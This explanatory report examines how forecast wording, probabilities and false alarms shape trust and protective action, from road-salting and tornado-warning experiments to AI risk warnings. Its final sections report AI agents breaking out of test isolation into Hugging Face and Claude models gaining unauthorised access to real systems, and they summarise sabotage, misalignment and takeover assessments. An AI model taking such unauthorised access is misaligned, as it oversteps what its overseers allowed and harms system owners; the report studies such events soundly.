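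When protection cost 25 tokens, the proportions were reversed, with about 28 false alarms and three misses. But these students usually paid for protection, so those who lost confidence in the forecasts became less willing to go without it when a forecast showed that the risk was worth taking. The villagers in the fable did the opposite and stopped protecting themselves after false alarms. The analysis pools both sets of students. It shows that forecasts of any kind lose influence as errors accumulate, and that forecasts with probabilities lose it more slowly, but it does not separately measure how false alarms affect people's willingness to protect themselves.

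### Explaining the advice

Advice might lose less influence if people knew how the forecaster arrived at it. In Bolton and Katok's first study, students learned only that following the advice would earn them the most money on average. In the second, 118 students at a university in Texas played the version in which protection cost 75 tokens. Everyone received advice, and half also saw the probability. Half of each group read an explanation that the advice came from comparing the cost of protection with the expected loss.

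The explanation did not significantly change how often students made the better choice. It did somewhat reduce the effect of errors. The estimates imply that each further error lowered the odds of following advice to pay by the following amounts:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 8% | 5% |
| Advice and probability | 3% | 5% |

The study again found that errors do less damage when people see a probability. Explaining the advice also helped, though apparently less, and students who already had the probability gained nothing from the explanation. A general statement that the forecaster has weighed the risks seems a poor substitute for the probability. Forecasters who cannot give a reliable probability might still help by explaining their reasoning.

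### The case for giving both

LeClerc argued that advice gives people a clear instruction, while a probability lets those with different tolerances for risk decide for themselves. Both experiments support adding a probability to advice. In Bolton and Katok's first study, adding a probability raised the share of students who correctly departed from the usual action from 62% to 82% when protection cost 75 tokens, and from 68% to 91% when it cost 25. It had no statistically significant effect on how often they correctly kept to the usual action. In the second study, however, students who saw a probability paid for unnecessary protection more often.

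There is less evidence for adding advice to a probability. Students who saw both were slightly better at keeping to the usual action than students who saw only the probability, and slightly worse at departing from it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Roulston and Smith would leave the advice out because the forecaster has to guess other people's costs to give it. In the experiments, everyone in a group had the same costs, so one piece of advice could suit them all. Outside the experiments, people's costs differ, so the same advice will be wrong for some of them.

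The main practical reason to keep the advice is that many people need to act quickly and may not know how high a probability should make them act. A family with eight minutes before a tornado has no time to work out what it would lose by sheltering. Clear advice exposes the forecaster to blame when nothing happens, but in Bolton and Katok's first study each error reduced compliance by about the same amount whether students saw a probability with advice or a probability alone.

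## Low probabilities that still call for action

Premise 3 is that people who are told the probability decide at least as well as people who are not. It held on average in the games about icy roads and token losses, but it is most doubtful when a large loss is possible but unlikely, as is usually the case before a disaster. In LeClerc's first road-salting game, some nights had a 17–23% chance of freezing, just above the point at which salting was worth its cost. Students who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted on 65% of those nights, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature.

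But when the chance was 10–16%, students with percentages salted needlessly 10% of the time, against 30% for the temperature-only group. The percentage had made them less willing to salt both above and below the threshold. Failing to salt above it cost them little, because at a 20% chance an unsalted road cost $1,200 on average and salt cost $1,000. The same reluctance costs much more when the possible loss is a hundred times the cost of protection.

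### Why a small number can discourage protection

One of the three possible causes LeClerc draws from earlier psychology is that people read a probability near zero as no risk at all. Another is that people tend to underestimate the probability of a rare event when they have learned about it by living through many occasions on which it didn't happen.

The third cause is that people tend to gamble when every option involves a loss. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Under one programme 400 people would certainly die, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The expected number of deaths is the same, but 78% chose the gamble. When the same options were worded as lives saved, 72% chose the certain one. Salting a road is a certain loss, so students may have preferred to risk not salting.

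LeClerc notes a weakness in this explanation. Kahneman and Tversky's theory also holds that people give too much weight to a small chance when someone describes it to them, which would make them overcautious. LeClerc answers that the theory fits a single gamble better than a long series of weather threats.

None of the three explanations accounts well for the difference between the groups. A chance of 17–23% is not close to zero, and every student faced the same outcomes and the same certain cost. Experience and gambling may explain why even the temperature-only group left the roads unsalted on half of these nights, but not why seeing a percentage made students even less willing to salt.

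The students' descriptions of their strategies suggest a simpler explanation, that they understood what a 20% chance meant but thought it was too low to justify salting. Among the minority who mentioned a cut-off for salting, the average was about 31%, whereas the best cut-off was 17%. Only two of the 155 students who saw percentages or frequencies described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Students who saw only "35°F" could not tell that the chance was 20%, so they had less reason to decide against salting.

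Whether a chance counts as high depends on the stakes, and specialists adjust for this. Ten of the 19 professional avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche. The lowest figure was eight slopes in 100. A skier who hears "likely" will probably turn back, but one who hears "8%" needs to know already that this is a high chance when the result may be death.

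### A 5% chance of a loss 100 times the cost

Suppose that moving stock out of a basement costs a shopkeeper $100, and a flood would destroy $10,000 worth of it. The cost-loss threshold is $100 divided by $10,000, or 1%. Over 100 warnings, each with a 5% chance of a flood, the shopkeeper can expect about five floods. Moving the stock every time would cost $10,000, while never moving it would cost about $50,000.

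The table shows how four shopkeepers might treat the same warning.

| How the shopkeeper treats "5%" | Comparison | Choice | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it as 5% | $100 against $500 | Moves the stock | $100 |
| Thinks it is exaggerated and assumes 2% | $100 against $200 | Moves the stock | $100 |
| Rounds it down to zero | $100 against nothing | Leaves the stock | $500 |
| Takes it as 5% but acts only above 30% | None | Leaves the stock | $500 |

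Disbelief does harm in this example only if it pushes a shopkeeper's estimate below the threshold for acting. The second shopkeeper cuts the forecaster's figure by more than half, to 2%, but still makes the right choice because 2% is above the threshold. The third shopkeeper's error is smaller in percentage points than mistaking 50% for 40%, but it crosses the threshold and multiplies the average cost by five.

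The third shopkeeper will be slow to learn from experience, because there is a 51% chance that the first 13 warnings will all end without a flood. If that happens, the cautious neighbours will have spent $1,300 each and the third shopkeeper nothing, so spending nothing will look like good judgement.

The third and fourth shopkeepers behave identically but need different help. The forecaster has to make a small chance feel real to the third, while the fourth already believes the number and needs to know that 1% is enough to justify acting.

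### Probabilities in tornado warnings

An American tornado warning covers a polygon drawn on a map. Everyone inside the polygon is under the same warning, although the chance of a tornado varies from place to place within it. The National Weather Service is considering warnings that would state those chances.

In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) compared the plain polygon with five formats that stated probabilities, two with colour and three with numbers alone. In both experiments, people who saw probabilities understood the chance of a tornado better and trusted the warning more.

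Whether probabilities improved people's decisions about sheltering depended on where the researchers drew the polygon's boundary. When it enclosed every place with at least a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions at low probabilities than people who saw only the polygon, and more correct ones at high probabilities. These effects cancelled out, so probabilities did not improve decisions overall. They did when the boundary was at around 30%.

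This fits the salting game, where students who used a cut-off tended to put it near 30%. If people tend to act at about that probability whatever the stakes, stating the probability will help them when the right threshold is near 30% but mislead them when it is much lower. A plain polygon drawn at 10% doesn't show how low the chance is, so some people shelter who would have stayed where they were if they had seen the number.

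Qin and colleagues also interviewed people who had experienced tornadoes. The interviewees said that at a 10% chance they would not shelter but would do something less drastic, such as looking for more information or passing the warning on.

Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues ran a longer game with a higher threshold in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*. They showed 489 students 40 approaching storms, with seven forecast updates for each. At every update, a student could give up 303 to 447 points to go to a shelter, decide against it, or wait. Students who had not sheltered lost 1,500 points if a tornado struck them. Some students saw the usual "watch" and "warning", and others saw a percentage, a range, a colour, or a colour with a range. The chance of a strike never exceeded 40%, and a warning appeared at 25%, when sheltering became the best choice.

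Students who saw a percentage sheltered from 26% of storms, while those who saw watches and warnings sheltered from 37%. The lower rate was an improvement, because students with percentages fell short of the best possible choices by an average of 4.1 points a storm. Those with watches and warnings fell short by 6.7, mostly because they sheltered too often. Sheltering only when a warning appeared would have given them a perfect result, but they overestimated the danger. When the true chance was 25–40%, their estimates were about 34 percentage points too high, compared with 18 for students with percentages.

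Gulacsik and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between precision and caution. Percentages also received the highest trust ratings, but these were significantly higher only than the ratings for colour alone, not those for watches and warnings.

### When colour stands for probability

Using colour instead of a number to make a low probability noticeable can mislead people about both the probability and the severity of a tornado. In Gulacsik and colleagues' game, colour produced the largest overestimates of probability, at 42 percentage points in the highest range, even though that range was orange, not red. Students also mistook colour for a sign of how violent the tornado would be. The researchers had told everyone that all the storms would bring winds of similar strength, but students who saw colours varied their severity ratings more than any other group. Adding a numerical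 range reduced both errors but did not eliminate them. *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues, 2020) reported the same two errors among people recruited online.

Overestimating the chance of a tornado makes people more cautious, but it also leads them to expect more tornadoes than will come, which brings back the cry-wolf effect that stating probabilities was meant to prevent. Confusing probability with severity can also make people less cautious. Gulacsik and colleagues point out that when a violent storm is unlikely to hit a particular place, its residents may take the mild colour on the map to mean that the tornado will be weak.

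In *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, Fields (2025) found some signs of this. Fields showed 347 people in the American Midwest and South either the usual solid red polygon or one with colours that marked the chance of a tornado. Nearly all of them had experienced a tornado or tornado warning. Each person saw three warnings, with their own location first near the start of the warning area, then in the middle and finally at the far end.

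Averaged over the three, people who saw the colour-coded probabilities were less inclined to take immediate action, at 3.77 on a five-point scale against 4.13. The average conceals a reversal in how they judged the danger:

| | Solid polygon | Colour-coded probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, first location (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 6.50 |
| Likelihood, third location (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 3.50 |
| Severity, first location (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 4.32 |
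| Severity, third location (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 2.18 |

Everyone saw the locations in the same order, so the third warning was always the one with the least danger. People who saw probabilities therefore had good reason to be less worried by it. Fields accepts this reading in the thesis abstract, but also writes of a decline over repeated exposures, as if people had tired of the probabilistic warnings. Whether they were too relaxed depends on how likely a tornado must be before people should take shelter. Half an hour in a basement is such a small inconvenience compared with a death that even a pale part of the map may call for it. The fall in severity ratings is harder to justify, because the colours represented only how likely the tornado was to arrive.

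Fields also reports that people who were more tired of tornado messages trusted forecasters more. This would be surprising evidence against the cry-wolf effect, but the result may be backwards. The only question about trust asked people whether they began to trust forecasters less when warnings repeatedly failed, so agreeing meant losing trust. Fields does not say whether the analysis reversed the answers. If it did not, the people who were more tired of messages were the ones losing trust.

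Probabilities can strengthen the response to a tornado warning. Miran (2018) estimated that they raised the chance of people sheltering immediately from 71% to 94% for a tornado less than 10 minutes away, and from 53% to 70% for one 10 to 20 minutes away. The chance that a tornado would form somewhere in the area made no significant difference. People evidently care about the danger to themselves, and a stated probability may well encourage them to shelter if it is high enough and the tornado is close.

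### Comparing the chance with the normal rate

In October 2011 forecasters saw signs of a snowstorm on the US east coast. New York City had not had measurable snow at that time of year since 1952. The storm was unlikely, but far more likely than on an ordinary October day. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* had suggested giving people that comparison, because the probabilities of rare and severe events are seldom high.

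The comparison is a ratio of odds:

**relative odds = odds in the forecast / odds on a typical day**

Suppose the chance of extreme cold tonight is 35%, and it has occurred on 400 of 10,000 past winter nights. Tonight's odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. The usual odds are 400/9,600, or 0.042. The forecaster would announce that the odds are about 13 times greater than on a typical winter night.

LeClerc tested this on 286 students with another version of the salting game. Regular salt cost $1,000 and prevented a $6,000 penalty for ordinary ice. At 0°F or below, regular salt did not work and the penalty was $12,000. A special salt cost $2,000 and worked at any temperature. One group saw only the forecast temperature, a second also saw percentages, and a third saw relative odds. On one of the 60 nights, the temperature dropped sharply, and LeClerc varied the chance that it would reach 0°F. The last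 three columns of the table show how many students bought the special salt that night.

| Chance of 0°F or below | Forecast temperature | Relative odds | Temperature only | With percentage | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6°F | 3.5 times | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 5°F | 6 times | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 3°F | 9.5 times | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 2°F | 13.5 times | 83% | 29% | 91% |

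Each percentage in the last three columns comes from only about 24 students, but the differences are very large. With a forecast of 3°F, three-quarters of the students who saw nothing else bought the special salt, compared with fewer than one in five of those who also read that there was a 24% chance of 0°F or below. Repeated non-events can hardly explain this difference, because the students had not seen a run of failed warnings about extreme cold in the game. Even on the night before, the chance had been only 5%.

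LeClerc's experiment does not show that relative odds caused needless protection. LeClerc considered the special salt unnecessary at a 10% chance because it cost a sixth of the penalty, and concluded that relative odds had made two-fifths of the group that received them overcautious. This calculation compares the special salt with doing nothing, but at a forecast of 6°F ordinary ice was practically certain, so the sensible alternative was regular salt. Regular salt cost $1,000 and left a 10% chance of a $12,000 penalty, for an average of $2,200. The special salt cost $2,000, so under the game's rules it was the better choice in every row of the table. The students given percentages were therefore even further from the best decision than LeClerc thought.

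Relative odds could easily cause needless protection, because a very rare event can become much more likely and still stay below the threshold for acting. If the chance of a flood rises from its usual one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the odds are ten times greater. The shopkeeper whose threshold is 1% would still be wrong to act, since moving the stock would cost $100 to avoid an average loss of $10. LeClerc cites medical research in which comparisons of this kind made people overcautious, and advises forecasters to use them only when they mean to persuade people to act.

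Relative odds were also of little use on ordinary nights, when the odds of freezing were usually no greater than normal. On those nights, students given relative odds made significantly worse decisions than students given percentages, and they trusted the forecasts less. No group saw a percentage and relative odds together, which might have conveyed that a chance was small but higher than normal.

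### Frequencies and stated thresholds

A gentler change is to replace "a 20% chance" with "20 out of 100 days like this". In the first salting game, students who saw frequencies left the roads unsalted on 54% of the nights with a 17–23% chance of freezing, compared with 65% for students who saw percentages. In a later game, where everyone who saw numbers also received advice, the figures were 51% and 60%. The rate was about ten points lower with frequencies in both games, which is promising, but LeClerc does not report a direct test of the difference and considered the two formats equivalent overall.

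The most obvious remedy for people who act only above 30% is to tell them the right threshold. LeClerc tested something close to this with 164 students. One group received advice about when to salt, along with the calculation behind the 17% threshold. Another group read that following the advice would give better results in the long run even if it often seemed wrong on the day. Neither explanation improved trust or decision quality. Students who read about the threshold failed to salt on 48% of the nights when the probability was just above 17%, compared with 43% for students who received the advice without an explanation.

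However, these students never saw the chance of freezing, so they could not compare it with the threshold. The later game showed the chance and gave advice but did not explain the threshold. Students who had both a percentage and a recommendation to salt still declined on 60% of those nights, so the recommendation alone did not overcome their feeling that the chance was too low. Bolton and Katok combined a probability with an explanation of the advice, but in a game where protection was worthwhile only when the probability was above 75%.

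An experiment on small probabilities would state the probability alongside the threshold for acting, as in "The chance of flooding is 5%, and moving your stock is worthwhile above 1%." The forecaster would have to know the shopkeeper's costs or publish thresholds for several typical users. Setting these thresholds would bring back some of the guesswork about other people's costs that stating a probability was meant to avoid, although users would be able to see the guesses.

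### Keeping trust but losing the response

In LeClerc's extreme-cold game, students given percentages rated their trust in the forecasts highest, at 2.58, compared with 2.33 for those given temperatures alone and 2.27 for those given relative odds. But they were also the least likely to protect the roads on the one night when a disaster threatened. Qin and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern with the 10% boundary. A format can therefore preserve trust in the source while weakening the response to its warnings, and a service that measured only trust would miss the weaker response.

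The conflict is hard to avoid because the low number itself causes it. A 5% forecast implies that the event probably won't happen, so a non-event is weak evidence against the forecast, but people may also see little point in preparing. Stated probabilities therefore protect a source's record best when they are low, which is also where premise 3 is least secure.

Some loss of response now could be worth accepting if it prevented a larger loss later. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people respond to the first flat warning and the share falls by one percentage point with each further warning, while 50% respond every time to a warning that states a low probability. The flat warnings draw more responses until the 21st, when the two formats are equal. The total number of responses to the probabilistic warnings doesn't catch up until the 41st. A tornado-prone county might issue that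 many warnings in 15 or 20 years, but a town below a volcano may never issue that many.

The people Qin and colleagues interviewed said they would not shelter at a 10% chance, but would look for information and tell others. This is reasonable because these steps take so little effort that they are worth taking even at a very low probability. A service that states a 10% chance could ask for these steps immediately and say at what probability it will ask people to shelter.

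## How AI warnings are worded and which have been called false alarms

A tornado warning specifies an event, a place and a time, and people can find out within an hour or so whether it came true. Warnings about AI rarely specify all three. Developers, researchers and forecasters word them in at least six ways, only some of which include a probability.

### Ratings from AI developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) labels a model's capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Such a label is a binary warning, because a model has either reached the threshold or not. But outsiders can test it without waiting for a disaster, because it describes a capability.

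Testers may still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July Claude models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating research.

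Developers also warn that they cannot rule out a danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against people using the model to build weapons of mass destruction. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. No later event can prove such a statement wrong, which protects the developer's record. Even if Opus 4 never helps anyone build a weapon, it will still be true that Anthropic had doubts in May 2025. The wording also doesn't indicate whether the danger is closer to 1% or 50%.

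Anthropic gives its overall assessments as verbal risk levels, which have gradually risen. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Early in 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible", and a later assessment called it very low but higher than before. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the level to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Axios headlined its story *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, which could not show how much the risk had risen.

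Someone who sees only these words cannot tell how much the risk has grown. If "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, a person whose threshold for acting was 1% could ignore both. If the words meant 0.5% and 2%, the same person would have a reason to act when the warning changed.

The same word can also hide very different degrees of confidence. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. A probability range could have shown this doubt. Both 0.1–0.5%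 and 0.01–5% might count as "low", but only the second shows that the assessors could be badly wrong.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk of the company's models automating research and causing a catastrophe as "very low". METR (2026) accepted the rating but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because there were no public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

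A "low" rating reassures people as much as it warns them. If a catastrophe follows, the rating will look wrong, and Jenkins and colleagues' experiments suggest that the developer will lose more credibility than if it had given a low numerical probability. The cry-wolf effect is more likely to arise if developers keep raising their ratings and people see nothing go wrong.

### Probabilities from surveys, forecasters and individuals

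Surveys and forecasting tournaments come closer to probabilistic warnings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3%.

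Prominent individuals also give estimates. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC there was a 10–20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. That is more than 25 times the forecasters' figure, for a much shorter period. A sensible listener would want to know why Hinton and the forecasters disagree before relying on either number. Nobody can settle the disagreement by checking the estimates against repeated outcomes, because human extinction could happen only once.

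The sixth form is a timeline distribution, which spreads the probability of some development over many years. Hinton gave a crude one in May 2023, predicting AI more intelligent than people in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". More detailed versions give the chance for each year, so readers can see how much probability falls after the most likely date.

| Form | Example | Probability | Event and period |
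|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold label | OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, 2026 | None | A capability the model already has |
| Verbal risk level | Anthropic's "low", August 2026 | In words | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models |
| Danger not ruled out | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | None | A capability the model may already have |
| Survey or tournament | AI researchers, late 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar, no deadline |
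| Individual estimate | Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| Timeline distribution | Hinton, May 2023 | A range of years | AI more intelligent than people |

Some warnings give even less detail than these. An Anthropic employee who resigned early in 2026 warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", but The Independent noted that the resignation statement gave no specifics about the crisis. Because the warning was so vague, nobody can ever call it a false alarm or use it to prepare.

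### The charge of crying wolf

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said he thought people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo compared fears about AI with earlier fears that trains and electricity would end the world.

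The comparison with trains is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of railway carriages might drive passengers mad, a much smaller harm than human extinction, which many leading AI researchers take seriously as a possibility. Roose's version deserves more attention because it describes a loss of credibility that may be happening now.

A critic needs a failed prediction to show that someone cried wolf. Critics of AI safety advocates often cite calls for regulation instead, but a person can call for precautions without predicting a disaster. A prediction also cannot fail before its deadline, and the 5-to-20-year range Hinton gave does not end until 2043.

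Some of the proposals were easy to call false alarms. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict controls on a category of AI models that it thought might threaten humanity's survival if badly misaligned. The category started at 10²³ computing operations in training, which several published models had already passed without disaster. The group had not predicted that those models would be catastrophic, but a threshold that covers existing, harmless models looks to most people like a false alarm.

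*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who dismiss caution because earlier alarms came to nothing. Its writer admits making this mistake about a US president's mental decline, after several false alarms had created "a false sense of security". This is only an anecdote, but it describes the cry-wolf effect in someone who later recognized the error. The essay finds the same reasoning in opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models.

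The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a related idea, *The Lemoine Effect*, named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. According to this account, the most easily alarmed person always raises an AI alarm too early. People rightly dismiss it, and then dismiss later versions because they already consider the worry foolish.

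A non-event should count less against an AI warning than against a tornado warning. This year's tornadoes are much like last year's, so the share of past warnings that were false is a fair guide to the next one. AI models become more capable each year, so five harmless models are weaker evidence that the sixth will be harmless. But an alarmist could make this argument forever, so it is convincing only if the person giving the warning also explains what the new model can do that the old ones could not.

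*Should we cry "wolf"?*, a short forum post, asks what a shepherd should do about a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Villagers who hear "wolf" will picture one that eats people, and may feel deceived when they see the small one. One reply suggests calling on the village to prepare for a real wolf, which would at least separate the present danger from the one expected later.

Several people have asked Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers and wrote *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over an early GPT model. Her instinct was to assure them that she could not recall anyone doing so. She came to think this was the wrong answer, because giving it meant accepting that even one warning that comes to nothing is shameful. People who believe that will wait for an undeniable danger before speaking up.

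Other critics direct the charge at the companies. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an essay on a personal website, objects that AI laboratories hint at extraordinary dangers while controlling the evidence, when it is released and how it is interpreted, so the public gets a warning that no neutral party has tested. The complaint is mainly about relational trust, since it concerns the companies' motives and would stand even if every warning proved correct.

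Anthropic gave such critics an example in 2026. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins to other people's systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

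Independent reviews answer part of the complaint. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and the company could veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had more access for its November review and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. These reviews are better than a company's assessment of itself, but they are not the neutral test demanded in the essay.

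### Four disputed warnings

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications". It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI gave no probability or deadline, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model in November.

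The feared wave of misuse did not follow GPT-2's release. The nine-month delay in releasing the full model probably doesn't explain this, because anyone could use it from November onwards. But the warning was about fake text, so it is a poor example of a failed prediction of catastrophe. The precaution was still reasonable if the delay did little harm.

Two open letters followed in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter included the question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The laboratories did not pause, and no catastrophe followed in those six months, but neither letter had predicted one in that time. Neither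 gave a probability or a date, so they cannot yet be scored, and the question in the March letter can never be scored because it is not a prediction.

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then exterminates humanity. As of December 2026, the main dates are still ahead, so it is too early to judge whether the scenario was right. Some of the intermediate steps look more plausible than they did. For example, Mowshowitz's list of complaints against Anthropic includes that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

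Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long and warned that the consequences "could be severe", but gave no numerical probability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network.

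The claim about the model's capability therefore came true. It is much harder to judge whether the restriction averted serious attacks, because nothing happens whether a precaution works or was never needed. The same problem arose with the "millennium bug". Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle the year 2000, and when little broke on 1 January, many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

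Motives are also disputed here, because a warning that a product is too powerful to sell may also advertise it. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists the delay to Mythos among decisions that were costly for Anthropic. A costly warning is better evidence of sincerity than a free one, but the public cannot easily check what the delay cost.

| Warning | Probability | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
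|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-2 | None | None | Did not come true |
| Open letters of 2023 | None | None | Not yet decidable |
| *AI 2027* | Spread over many years | 2027 as the most likely year | Not yet decidable |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | None | Already present | Came true |
| Severe harm from such models | None | "Before long" | Not yet decidable, possibly averted |

Only one of these warnings clearly failed, but four famous cases are not enough to show how often AI warnings fail. Nobody keeps a record of AI warnings like the National Weather Service's record of tornado warnings, and many AI warnings are too vague to include in one. Critics and supporters can therefore each cite the cases that suit them, but neither can show what is typical.

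### How a range became a date

*AI 2027* came with probabilities. It stated in a note that its authors' median date for human-level AI was somewhat later than the date in the scenario, which was closer to their single most likely year. The most likely year can still be improbable. If 2027 had a 20% chance, for instance, and every other year had less, 2027 would be the best guess but would still have an 80% chance of being wrong.

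At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a revised forecast with somewhat later dates. The Guardian reported it in January 2026 under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the opening described Kokotajlo as having rolled back a timeline for AI doom. Kokotajlo had already pointed out that the team's timelines were longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. The article explained further down that 2027 had been a most likely guess, but people who read only the headline would have thought that an expert had set a date for the end of humanity and then postponed it.

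The newspaper was only partly to blame. "AI 2027" has a year in its title but gives its probabilities in notes and supplements, and a story in which AI takes over in a particular month is far more memorable than a probability curve. A probability can protect a warning only if the people who later judge the warning know about it. If 2027 passes quietly, many people will judge the forecast by its title, much as Yeung's participants judged a football prediction by the team it named.

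### Warnings borne out in 2026

Some warnings about AI capabilities and behaviour came true in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found in August that about 700 agents had taken part. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

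Researchers had already considered this kind of danger before the break-in. METR had assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed, and then checked about 481 million more and found nothing comparable.

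The fourth incident happened in January, seven months before Anthropic discovered it. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and in February the company published a report on that model's risks without knowing about the incident. Unlike a weather service, which usually learns of a tornado within hours, an AI company can miss an event in its own records. People who judge its warnings by the events they hear about may therefore have incomplete information.

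These successes show that models can break into networks and that agents sometimes do so without permission. That makes some routes to catastrophe more plausible, though it does not prove every AI warning right. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance before July might reasonably raise the figure afterwards, but the break-in did not show whether 5% had been right.

### Whether people are tired of AI warnings

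American polls show little sign that years of warnings have worn the public out. Such fatigue should have lowered concern about AI, or at least stopped it from rising. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Quinnipiac University found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in April 2025, and 55% in March 2026.

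Later polls also found widespread concern. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% to 54%), but majorities in both parties said so. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

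Concern has therefore not collapsed overall, at least in the United States. But none of these polls measured whether people trust particular warnings or respond to them. Someone may worry about tornadoes in general and still ignore a particular siren.

People can also worry about AI for reasons unrelated to warnings of catastrophe. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Someone who stopped listening to predictions of extinction years ago could still say AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs.

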